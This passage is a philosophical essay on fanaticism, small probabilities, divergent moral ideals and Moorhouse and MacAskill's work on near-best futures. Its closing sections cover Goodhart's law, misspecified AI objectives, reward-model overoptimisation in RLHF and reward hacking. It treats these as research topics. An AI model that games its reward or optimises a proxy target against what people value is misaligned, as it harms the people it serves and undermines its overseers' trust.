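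Ignoring small differences is risky when many people do it. If a million people each cut the risk of extinction by 10^-8, they would together cut it by one percentage point, which is worth 10^14 lives on Bostrom's figures. Yet each of them would ignore her own contribution if she applied Buffon's threshold. Wilkinson makes a related point against Monton, who argues that nobody lives long enough to benefit from such bets. Monton's argument may be a good reason for caution with one's own life, but the world's fate depends on the choices of many people.

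Thresholds also seem to make tiny changes in probability absurdly important. A chance just above the threshold counts even if the benefit is trivial, while an almost equal chance just below it counts for nothing, however large the prize. Barrett replies that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain clearly isn't one. Similarly, no single trade with the devil seems to turn a real chance into a negligible one. This explains why every trade looks acceptable, but not when the dying person should stop.

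Barrett acknowledges another problem, which vagueness does not help solve. Under difference-making discounting, each ticket the dying person accepts becomes the baseline for judging the next offer. Each trade then lowers her chance of winning by a tiny amount, which she ignores, and multiplies her possible gain by ten. She can accept every trade in the chain and then pay to return to where she started.

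Both kinds of discounting can also make someone reject an option that she would choose whatever she learned. Suppose she ignores chances of 5% or less, and there is a 10% chance that two boxes are both winners. Otherwise, both are losers. If they are winners, the risky box has an even chance of holding $1,000,000 or nothing, and the safe one holds $1,000. If they are losers, the risky box holds $20 and the safe one $10. The million has only a 5% chance overall, so she ignores it and picks the safe box. But once she learns whether the boxes are winners or losers, she prefers the risky one either way.

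Barrett defends moderation, his name for rejecting fanaticism, by comparing these drawbacks. Fanatics can lose any amount of money in the St Petersburg trades, so he thinks inconsistency over time is no reason to become a fanatic. This is a good answer to the claim that moderation is uniquely incoherent. It leaves open which moderate theory to adopt, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

Someone who is undecided between moral theories may still end up reckless. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she handles her uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory will make her reckless.

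### If the future has no expected value

Defenders of expected value theory assume that there is an expected value to maximise. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the future might not have one, even if every possible outcome has a finite value.

His simplest illustration is the *Pasadena game*. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and if this happens on flip n, the result has a value of 2^n/n, which is positive when n is odd and negative when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

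1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

Added in this order, the terms have a sum that approaches about 0.69. If we add two gains for every loss, the sum of the same terms approaches about 1.04. Other orders can give any total. Since nothing about the game makes one order correct, the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson suggests that the far future could be similar. In his model, life spreads into clusters so distant that no catastrophe can reach them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to start another as to die out, and the average year of life in them may be good or bad. Extremely large totals are improbable, but their probability shrinks so slowly that the possible gains and the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, each add up to infinity. The expected value of the future is then undefined, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

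He calls the model very speculative, but mixing it with any other forecast, at any probability above zero, leaves the combined forecast without an expected value, so Bostrom's multiplication would have no answer. Expected value theory then can't rank two breakfast cereals as equally good, even if they have exactly the same effects on the future. It also can't rank saving a child above doing nothing, a good long future above a bad one, or a lower risk of extinction above a higher one.

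One way out is to be sensitive to risk, so that the most extreme totals count for less. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory. He trims an equal share of probability from the best and worst ends of the forecast, calculates the expected value of the rest, and finds the number it approaches as the trimmed share shrinks to zero. Comparing options in a similar way gives sensible answers to all of these questions, but it violates a standard axiom about mixing options. It also brings back fanaticism, because if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however slight, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today.

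The argument is only as strong as the claim that we must take every tiny probability seriously. Tail discounting also removes part of the forecast, but only a fixed share, so the expected value of what remains is finite. Wilkinson's model therefore poses little problem for someone who already ignores tiny probabilities.

### How people combine chances and numbers

People seem to take both probability and the number of lives into account when they judge more familiar cases. In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, the psychologists Shenhav and Greene (2010) scanned people's brains while they judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save a group. The researchers varied the size of the group and the chance that its members would die without the sacrifice.

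Activity in two brain regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, tracked the expected number of lives lost or saved. Activity in the right anterior insula tracked probability. Shenhav and Greene concluded that such moral decisions rely on the same circuits as choices about material rewards. This is decent evidence that people combine probability with the number of lives, but it doesn't show that they multiply the two accurately. Brain activity could rise with expected lives even if a tenfold increase in lives had far less than ten times the effect on a person's judgement. Participants also differed in how much the probability of death affected their answers.

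Other studies suggest that people handle even moderately small probabilities poorly. Wilkinson cites a finding that jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was one in 100 or one in 1,000,000. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, their dismissal of a 10^-18 chance is weak evidence of a principled threshold. Correcting the mistake would make them take small chances more seriously, as Wilkinson wants, but it wouldn't follow that they should take *every* chance seriously.

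Wording can also change how people weigh a gamble against a sure rescue. It did so for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease scenario, even though both options saved 200 lives in expectation.

The studies that come closest to astronomical stakes are surveys by Coleman and colleagues, who asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. But participants gave the probability of extinction rather than the probability of preventing it, and the question didn't specify how many future lives to count.

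None of these studies asked people to choose between a sure rescue and a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of a vast future, or led them through a series of trades from one to the other. A researcher could offer the same people the trades in both directions, starting once from the sure rescue and once from the tiny chance, to see whether they stopped at the same place.

If participants accepted every trade and then asked for their first ticket back, their answers would conflict, but it would be hard to say which answer was the mistake. They would have reached the outcome they reject by applying the same reasonable judgement at every step. By contrast, when people prefer saving 225 lives to saving 230 because the smaller number is a larger share of its group, checking their answers for consistency helps them notice the error.

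## Agreement on basic goods and disagreement on the ideal future

Two donors could both back Barrett's long shot in the hope of a future with 10^27 happy lives, yet disagree about what makes a life happy. If one thinks happiness is pleasure and the other thinks it is getting what you want, they will probably still support the same hospitals. Their disagreement would matter much more if one of them got to design the future.

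### Why agreement might end at the extremes

The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) begins *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* by observing that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip too, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. The same is true of any two qualities that are closely but imperfectly correlated, because whoever ranks highest on one usually gets there partly through something that doesn't help with the other.

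Alexander thinks the word "happiness" covers several such qualities. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. We can tell that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain without choosing between these measures, because they agree. We learn the word from easy cases like that one, so two people can learn it slightly differently and not find out until someone asks them whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

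Alexander thinks we learn morality in the same way. Every moral system that people take seriously condemns stealing from the poor and approves of giving to charity, because we judge a system's plausibility largely by whether it fits such cases. Beckstead made a similar point about the many curves that pass through the same data. The systems disagree about cases far from the familiar ones. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism, taken to the limit, would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would have us all singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

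He doubts that the comparison with arm and grip strength captures how far moral systems diverge. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a religious believer would consider a universe of drugged rats an abomination rather than a close second best. He prefers to compare moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red and Green lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, where a passenger doesn't need to know which line she is on, but they end on opposite sides of the map.

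Alexander finds the same division in himself. He feels morally drawn to follow both lines at once, so both destinations repel him. He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it, and that anyone who believes in independent moral facts can try to do what is actually right.

One reader of the essay suggested taking several formulas that agree about familiar cases, scoring each option on all of them, and choosing the option with the highest minimum score. This would protect against outcomes that are terrible according to any one formula, but it would rarely lead to the future that anyone considers ideal. Another reader thought we should steer the world away from extreme choices altogether.

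### What a correlation of 0.9 implies

The statistics are worth working through, because they support a weaker conclusion than people often draw from them. Suppose two moral views, A and B, each give every option a score, with the average option at 0 and one standard deviation as the unit. Suppose also that the scores are jointly normal, which means that they follow bell curves and that one view's scores predict the other's along a straight line with random scatter. If the correlation is 0.9, an option that scores z on view A has an expected score on view B of

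0.9z.

The best of a thousand random options on view A will typically score about 3.2, the best of a million about 4.9 and the best of a billion about 6.1. If A's supporters choose from the billion, B's supporters can expect the chosen option to score about 5.5 on their own view, compared with 6.1 for their favourite. This gap of 0.6 is nearly twice the gap with a thousand options, but it is still only 10% of their favourite's score. The two sides will almost never choose the same option from a very long list, but each will think the other's choice is excellent.

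The zero point for these percentages is the average option. If the zero point were extinction instead, the share would differ somewhat but still approach 90% as z grew. On these assumptions, we would lose nearly everything only if the correlation were near zero.

The loss can be much larger if value has a heavy tail, meaning a few options are worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose the bell curves describe the *logarithm* of value, so each standard deviation multiplies value by ten. An option at z is then worth 10^z on view A but typically only 10^(0.9z) on view B.

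| Standard deviations above average on view A | Share of the possible value on view B, if value follows a bell curve | Typical share, if each standard deviation multiplies value by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 4 | 90% | 40% |
| 6 | 90% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% |

A random search would find an option ten standard deviations above the mean only about once in 10^23 tries, though deliberate design might do better. The heavy tail also has to come from something on which the views differ. If the enormous values come mostly from something that matters on both views, such as the number of people who flourish, then the best future on one view will also be very good on the other.

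The correlation could also fail outside the range of options used to estimate it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes this argument in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. It is related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working once people optimise for it. Two sets of values may rank a limited range of options similarly, but an extreme search covers a much larger range, where an option's top score on one set of values may not predict its score on the other at all. Carlsmith says that the argument isn't airtight and that it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

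### Theories of wellbeing

Theories of what makes a life go well probably provide the best explanation. *Hedonism* counts only good and bad experiences. *Preference-satisfaction* theories count people getting what they want. *Objective-list* theories also count things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that the three have similar practical implications today because money, education and health help people on all of them.

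An example shows how this agreement could end. A hedonist and a preference theorist each plan how to spend a budget. On both theories, each of the first 100 units they spend on health produces 3 units of wellbeing, and after that everyone is healthy. Any other spending produces 1 unit of wellbeing on one theory and none on the other.

With a budget of 100, their plans are identical. With a budget of a million, the hedonist spends 100 on health and 999,900 on bliss, for a total of 1,000,200 units on her own theory. On the preference theory, her plan produces only 300 units, or 0.03% of what the same money could have bought. Their plans diverge because they have run out of things that are good on both theories, even though neither person has changed her mind and there is no heavy tail.

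The example is exaggerated, since bliss and satisfied preferences usually overlap. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might be able to separate them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine "happiness machines" that live in constant bliss without autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, a future full of these machines would lack nearly everything worth having, while on hedonism, a future of friendship, striving and discovery might be a huge waste of resources that could have supported the machines.

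### How far a wonderful future could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure such losses against a *best feasible future*, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They give this future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A *mostly-great future* has a value above 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", has a value above 0.9.

Gambles define the values in between. For example, a future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The scale therefore relies on the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views don't fit the scale.

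Moorhouse and MacAskill's main test case is a *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it seems bizarre, but they think even this future probably falls short of "mostly great", which means it would be no better than a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

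Part of their case is that people often fail to notice serious moral errors. On many moral views, the present world already contains a catastrophe: over 70 million abortions a year for opponents of abortion, millions of children dying of preventable diseases for cosmopolitans, and mass extinction of species for environmentalists. A rich and contented civilisation could also make serious errors. It might own digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or give them votes and let them outnumber humans when something about human values was worth protecting. It might let whoever arrived first keep the resources of other star systems, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or choose the wrong population size. For most of these choices, no option avoids serious error on every reasonable view.

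One such mistake could destroy most of a future's value if that value is the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example with six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

More generally, if there are N independent factors and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is 2^−N. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th is 0.48. The 99.99th percentile, which is used to define a best feasible future, is about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures are worth at least half of that.

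The result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If we average them instead, about 62% of futures pass the halfway mark. The result also depends on assuming that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right might tend to get the others right too, which would make high scores occur together. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, about 13% of futures would be mostly great even if we multiply. The product model shows how a future could be good in most ways and still fall far short, but it gives little reason to think that 0.6% is the right figure.

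### The case for being easily satisfied

Many people would reject the idea that value is fragile in this way. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *easygoing liberalism*, what matters is that people get to live the lives they want, not exactly which lives they choose. Abundance and freedom would then be enough for a mostly-great future.

Someone who holds this view can point out that few of us would accept a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction when we could have the common-sense utopia for certain. This preference makes sense if value has an upper limit, because a hundred billion wonderful lives at a time may already achieve most of the value possible.

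Moorhouse and MacAskill reply by considering how value might depend on resources. If value is proportional to resources, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because humanity could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. To get close to the best possible future, a civilisation would also need to use its resources in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of different uses is heavy-tailed, with a few uses far better than the rest, partly because people describe a few of their experiences that way.

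In one preliminary survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is fairly weak evidence, because people may not be able to measure intensity on such a scale. It also covers only humans, while the argument is about what very different minds could experience.

A ceiling on value helps less than it seems to. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe and there are many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it. The value humanity adds is then roughly proportional to its resources again, much as a large background population made the average view behave like a sum.

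If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose x star systems of good lives are worth x/(x + 1), so one system is worth half the maximum. A civilisation fills 10^22 star systems with good lives, except for one that is full of suffering.

- If the view applies the curve to good and bad separately, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad counts for −0.5. The total is 0.5, which is only just on the threshold for mostly great, and a second bad system would lower it to 0.33.
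- If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve, the suffering makes almost no difference and the total stays at nearly 1.

The version that subtracts bad from good first is the easygoing one. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it gives strange results when good and bad nearly cancel. A million galaxies of suffering and a million galaxies of happiness would together be worth no more than extinction, but adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make the future mostly great.

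That is a real drawback, but the objection relies on an intuition about a million galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask us to set aside the equally strong intuition that supports the common-sense utopia, so an easygoing liberal could fairly ask why the one about galaxies deserves more trust.

Someone might instead be unsure which view is right. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person splits her credence equally among an unbounded view, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just high enough to count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this calculation because it treats the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method,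 that discovery should have reduced the unbounded view's influence on familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. They prefer methods that give unbounded views more influence, which make the common-sense utopia look worse.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Even if very few possible futures are close to the best one, people can still reach one of them if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay by the same two philosophers, examines whether people would come to agree on which future is best and want to bring it about.

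There are good reasons for hope. Some moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could correct many errors of fact and reasoning, and could raise arguments that no human has thought of. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women's rights have also improved in much of the world over the last few centuries. A surprising number of readers of the essay's drafts thought that, given the right conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering and pursuing the best future.

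Forethought replies in part that much of today's agreement is about goods useful for almost any purpose, like the health spending in the example above. Some of the remaining agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A society that no longer needed to trade or keep the peace with others might have less reason to adopt their values.

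The essay also compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must be close together, but this doesn't tell us how far apart they will be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by only one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection, so people's current agreement may be like the walkers' closeness after ten metres.

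The comparison works only if nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. If better arguments usually persuade people, those who start far apart could end up closer together. The experiments on population ethics and proportion dominance give this some support, because prompting people to reflect moved their average answer in a consistent direction. But a shift in the average doesn't show that people came to agree, and the reflection was brief. Philosophers have reflected for much longer and still disagree about most of these questions.

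Past moral progress is also hard to extrapolate. We judge past changes by the values that prevailed, so they would look like progress to us whatever had caused them. Progress often came about because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do that, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. *Moral realists* believe there are. If they are right, reflection might lead everyone to the same beliefs, but the truth could be so alien that few people would want to act on it. Some realists think moral beliefs motivate us by their nature. If so, people might avoid learning anything that would make them act against their interests. Others think someone can fully accept a moral truth without being motivated to act on it.

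*Anti-realists* deny that there are objective moral facts. On one common version, the right values for each person are the ones she would endorse after ideal reflection. This makes it easier to explain why people would be motivated to act on the right values, but harder to explain why their values would converge. To want the same future, even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity and how far to move from their starting views. Nothing about the world would require them to answer these questions the same way.

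Forethought thinks this makes widespread convergence unlikely. The anti-realist part of its argument seems stronger, because it identifies specific questions on which reflection could divide people, while the realist part depends on a guess that the moral truth would be alien to us. We also don't know how many people would want to act on the views they would reach after long reflection. In the essay's example, a woman buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of thought she would no longer favour her partner over a stranger, but she probably won't change her plans. Forethought suspects that most people would regard such a reflective self as alien or irrelevant, though it doesn't support this with a survey.

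### Whether people differ from each other as AIs might differ from us

Carlsmith reaches a similar problem through a debate about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that human value is "fragile". For instance, a powerful AI that had nearly the right values but lacked our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever, and Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be almost worthless. In this debate, the standard example of an AI with the wrong values is a "paperclipper", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

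Carlsmith points out that the general argument isn't limited to AIs. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, and if they still endorsed it after reflection, they would be paperclippers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have similar brains to classical utilitarians and often move in the same circles, but their ideal universe could be an empty one, while classical utilitarians want one full of bliss. Even classical utilitarians might split over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Selfishness creates a more ordinary conflict, since each person wants good things for themselves.

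If small differences in values are disastrous, the argument has no obvious stopping point. A person's values might change slightly after she reads a book or falls in love, so she couldn't trust even her future self with the universe. Carlsmith describes this conclusion without endorsing it. He thinks many people, given such power, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips.

One objection is that humans share genes, brain structures and ways of growing up, so they should end up much closer to each other than to an AI. Carlsmith accepts that the differences between humans may be smaller, but he asks how small they would have to be. He thinks that "most people would converge after reflection" is a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended.

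The essay on convergence also argues that if the target is narrow, shared human preferences are too imprecise to guide everyone to it. Something outside human nature would have to lead people to agree, such as the strength of the arguments or the felt goodness of certain experiences, and this could affect aliens and AIs too. Forethought therefore finds it more plausible that many kinds of mind would converge, or that almost none would, than that humans would converge only with each other.

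A more promising objection is that many people care about others getting what *they* want. Such a person wouldn't fill every galaxy with her own favourite experience, because her ideal future leaves room for other people's ideals. Two such people could have quite different tastes and still rate each other's ideal futures highly. If they would still care about this after reflection, their disagreement remains but is less dangerous.

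### Trade between people with different ideals

People don't need to agree about the best future if they can divide it up. A collector with a small share of the world's wealth could buy most of the surviving coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Forethought thinks similar trades are the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

In the paper's main example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and gets everything it wanted, while the utilitarians take every other galaxy and lose only one in 20 billion. Groups could also trade because one wants resources sooner or is more willing to take risks. AI could help them find good bargains and make contracts that nobody could break.

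Trade achieves much less when both groups always want more resources and want them for different things. If the hedonist and the preference theorist in the earlier example each control half of the budget of a million, each can get about half of what she wanted. If the hedonist controls only 1%, she gets little more than 1%. They could do better with a "hybrid good" that satisfies both. If each unit spent on it produced 0.9 units of wellbeing on both theories, each could get about 90% of what she wanted. But the more specific their ideals are, the less likely such a good is to exist. For example, two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

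Greater wealth could make this problem more common. Even very rich people might not run out of selfish wants and start spending the rest of their money on others. Some might want endless copies of themselves, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, which Forethought estimates is only about 6% of the income their wealth could produce. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would still make up only about 1% of those who always want more, and they might not agree with each other.

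Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob pays her. If she carries out the threat, she causes suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. On views that count good and bad separately, even a few such threats could cancel out most of the value of an otherwise excellent future.

Trade also requires many groups to hold some power. If only a few people controlled the future, the best moral view might have no supporters among them. A majority could also ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it.

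In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The prospect of convergence and trade later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after closer analysis he settled on 5–10%. This is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model. A future at 5% of its potential could still be far better than the present.

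The estimate affects whether preventing catastrophe or improving the future would add more value. In one of MacAskill's examples, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, and the future is worth 10% of its potential if it does. Removing the risk entirely would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the potential value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. An easygoing liberal who put the value of a surviving future at 90% would conclude the opposite, because removing the risk would add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%.

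## What happens when a fixed statement of value is optimised

A *value target* is an explicit statement or formula of what is good, used to choose among options. An *optimiser* is anything that searches for the option with the highest score, such as a ministry with a cost-benefit rule or an AI system. A reader who finds MacAskill's factor of 36 absurd can go back and question his assumptions, but a system that carries out the highest-scoring option won't do this unless its designers add that step.

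### Two targets that agree about every rescue

Suppose N good lives are worth N on target A and N/(1 + N/10^10) on target B. The two values are nearly equal when N is small, but the value on target B never exceeds ten billion.

| Lives | Value on A | Value on B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.9999999975 | 1.0000000005 |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 1.0001 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 5 billion | 2 |
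| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 9.9 billion | 101 |
| 10^16 | 10^16 | just under 10 billion | about 1 million |

The targets differ by 0.01% at a million lives and by a factor of a million at 10^16, Bostrom's low estimate of future lives. Both always rank more lives above fewer, so the coastguard's choice can't show which target the coastguard follows. In principle, a gamble could. Someone who follows A is indifferent between saving 500,000 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving a million, while someone who follows B needs a 50.0025% chance to be indifferent. But people in the kidney study departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on hard pairs, and no realistic survey could detect a difference of 0.0025 percentage points when answers vary that much.

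Suppose an optimiser can either save five million people for certain or take a one-in-100,000 chance of creating 10^16 good lives. If we count only these lives, the gamble is 20,000 times better under A and about 50 times worse under B.

An optimiser can choose an extreme outcome without being designed to seek one. Its designers fit the target to cases that people have judged, but the optimiser searches all the outcomes it could bring about. If the score keeps rising with the number of lives, it will choose the option with the most lives. A more capable optimiser can bring about outcomes on a larger scale, so its choice will tend to be further from the cases that people have judged.

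### Goodhart's law

As in Carlsmith's argument about extreme searches, the measure fails because something optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Part of the problem is that selection favours overestimates. Each option's score is its true value plus some error, so the highest score out of a million is probably due in part to an error in that option's favour. In the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, a measure tracks value well over its ordinary range but not at its extremes. For example, if B is the truth, A overstates value by only 1% at a hundred million lives and by 10% at a billion, but by a factor of a million at 10^16.

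The damage from selection depends on how large the errors can get. If value and error both follow bell curves, searching harder still helps, as it did for the two moral views with a correlation of 0.9.

The result is worse if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are vastly larger than the rest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If only the error has a heavy tail, the extreme value is nearly always the error, and the option with the top score may be no better than one picked at random. Moral targets could easily have heavy-tailed errors, because the gap between A and B grows without limit as the number of lives rises.

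### Leaving something out of the target

A target can also fail because it leaves out something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with limited resources in which a person cares about several features but gives an AI system a target that includes only some of them. They worked out conditions under which optimising any such target indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

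The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, explains the mechanism and illustrates it with two features, happiness and beauty. True value is their sum, neither can fall below zero, and resources allow only combinations in which 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. The target counts happiness alone. Starting from 3 of each, an optimiser might take this path:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
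|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The target's score goes up at every step. True value also goes up at first, because the starting point left some resources unused. Once those are used up, the optimiser can only increase happiness by reducing beauty. Each such trade raises the score, so the optimiser continues until beauty reaches its minimum.

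Neth points out that this doesn't always make things worse. Starting from 2 of each, the same search ends at the same place, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The loss is limited because beauty can't fall below a minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees great harm only if some neglected feature can fall far enough, and it doesn't apply to any account of value that limits how bad things can get.

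He proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature missing from the target is above its minimum today and every achievable world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. If it holds, optimising the target for long enough must leave us worse off than we are now. The theorem does not establish how long that would take.

People disagree about whether the condition holds for a moral target. Suppose the target counts happiness but not autonomy, and the optimiser fills the universe with the happiness machines that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. Someone who thinks a world without autonomy is worse than the present, however happy it is, accepts Actual Balance and should expect a disaster. A hedonist rejects Actual Balance because she thinks the target leaves out nothing that matters.

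### Targets learned from people's comparisons

Chatbot developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they learn one from examples. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model, instead of people, as the source of true preferences. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the proxy. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the gold score rose with the square root of the *KL divergence* up to a certain point, then fell. KL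 divergence measures how far training has moved the probabilities of the chatbot's answers from where they started.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appears both when developers retrain the chatbot and when they generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Newer training methods haven't removed it. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

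Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of human feedback. They modelled the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that the average improvement can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons can support an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, a million at most 5.4, and a trillion at most 7.5, however hard the optimiser searches. Pushing K well past ln(pM) brings no further benefit and risks making the answers worse.

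They then tested the shape of this law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to make up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives, including when they added noise to the comparisons.

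These experiments are good evidence that a target can match people's comparisons and still be a poor guide when it is optimised hard. They are weaker evidence of how a moral target would fail. The researchers could detect the failure because they had a gold score and could see it fall. Nobody has a gold score for a future with 10^16 people, so the same failure there might not show up in any measurement.

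The theory also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so comparisons provide no information about an answer that appears in none of them. If moral judgements worked like that, we could learn nothing from people's choices between lifeboats about how they would judge choices between galaxies. Moral principles avoid this problem because they generalise, but A and B are both generalisations from the same choices.

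### Whether any fixed target could be safe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed target that scores outcomes, rather than the acts that lead to them, produces a catastrophe if the optimiser is capable enough. In their model, random or simple behaviour is fairly harmless, because serious damage requires competence.

Their argument depends on how much information about people's values the target would have to contain. In the simplest version, each outcome is independently safe or unsafe, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The target therefore has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one will probably be attainable. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and one in a billion is attainable. For the optimiser to reach a safe outcome even half the time, the target must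 contain about nine billion bits of information about people's values, or roughly a gigabyte. With more realistic descriptions of outcomes, they expect the requirement to be too large to meet.

The independence assumption also matters a lot here. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes into clusters that are all equally good, and argue that the requirement stays very large. But they still treat each cluster's value as independent of the others, whereas a principle such as "suffering is bad" applies to an enormous number of clusters at once. I think their theorem is a strong argument against specifying values through a list of verdicts and a weaker one against specifying them through a moral theory, though it doesn't show that any particular theory is safe.

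### How consistently language models judge

Designers might replace the formula with the moral judgements of a language model, which has learned from a great many human ones. This would help only if the model's judgements were reasonably consistent.

An early attempt was Delphi, a model released in 2021 and trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. It rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) observed that this ranking doesn't show which principle Delphi had learned, because a utilitarian and someone who thinks both acts are wrong would probably both agree with it.

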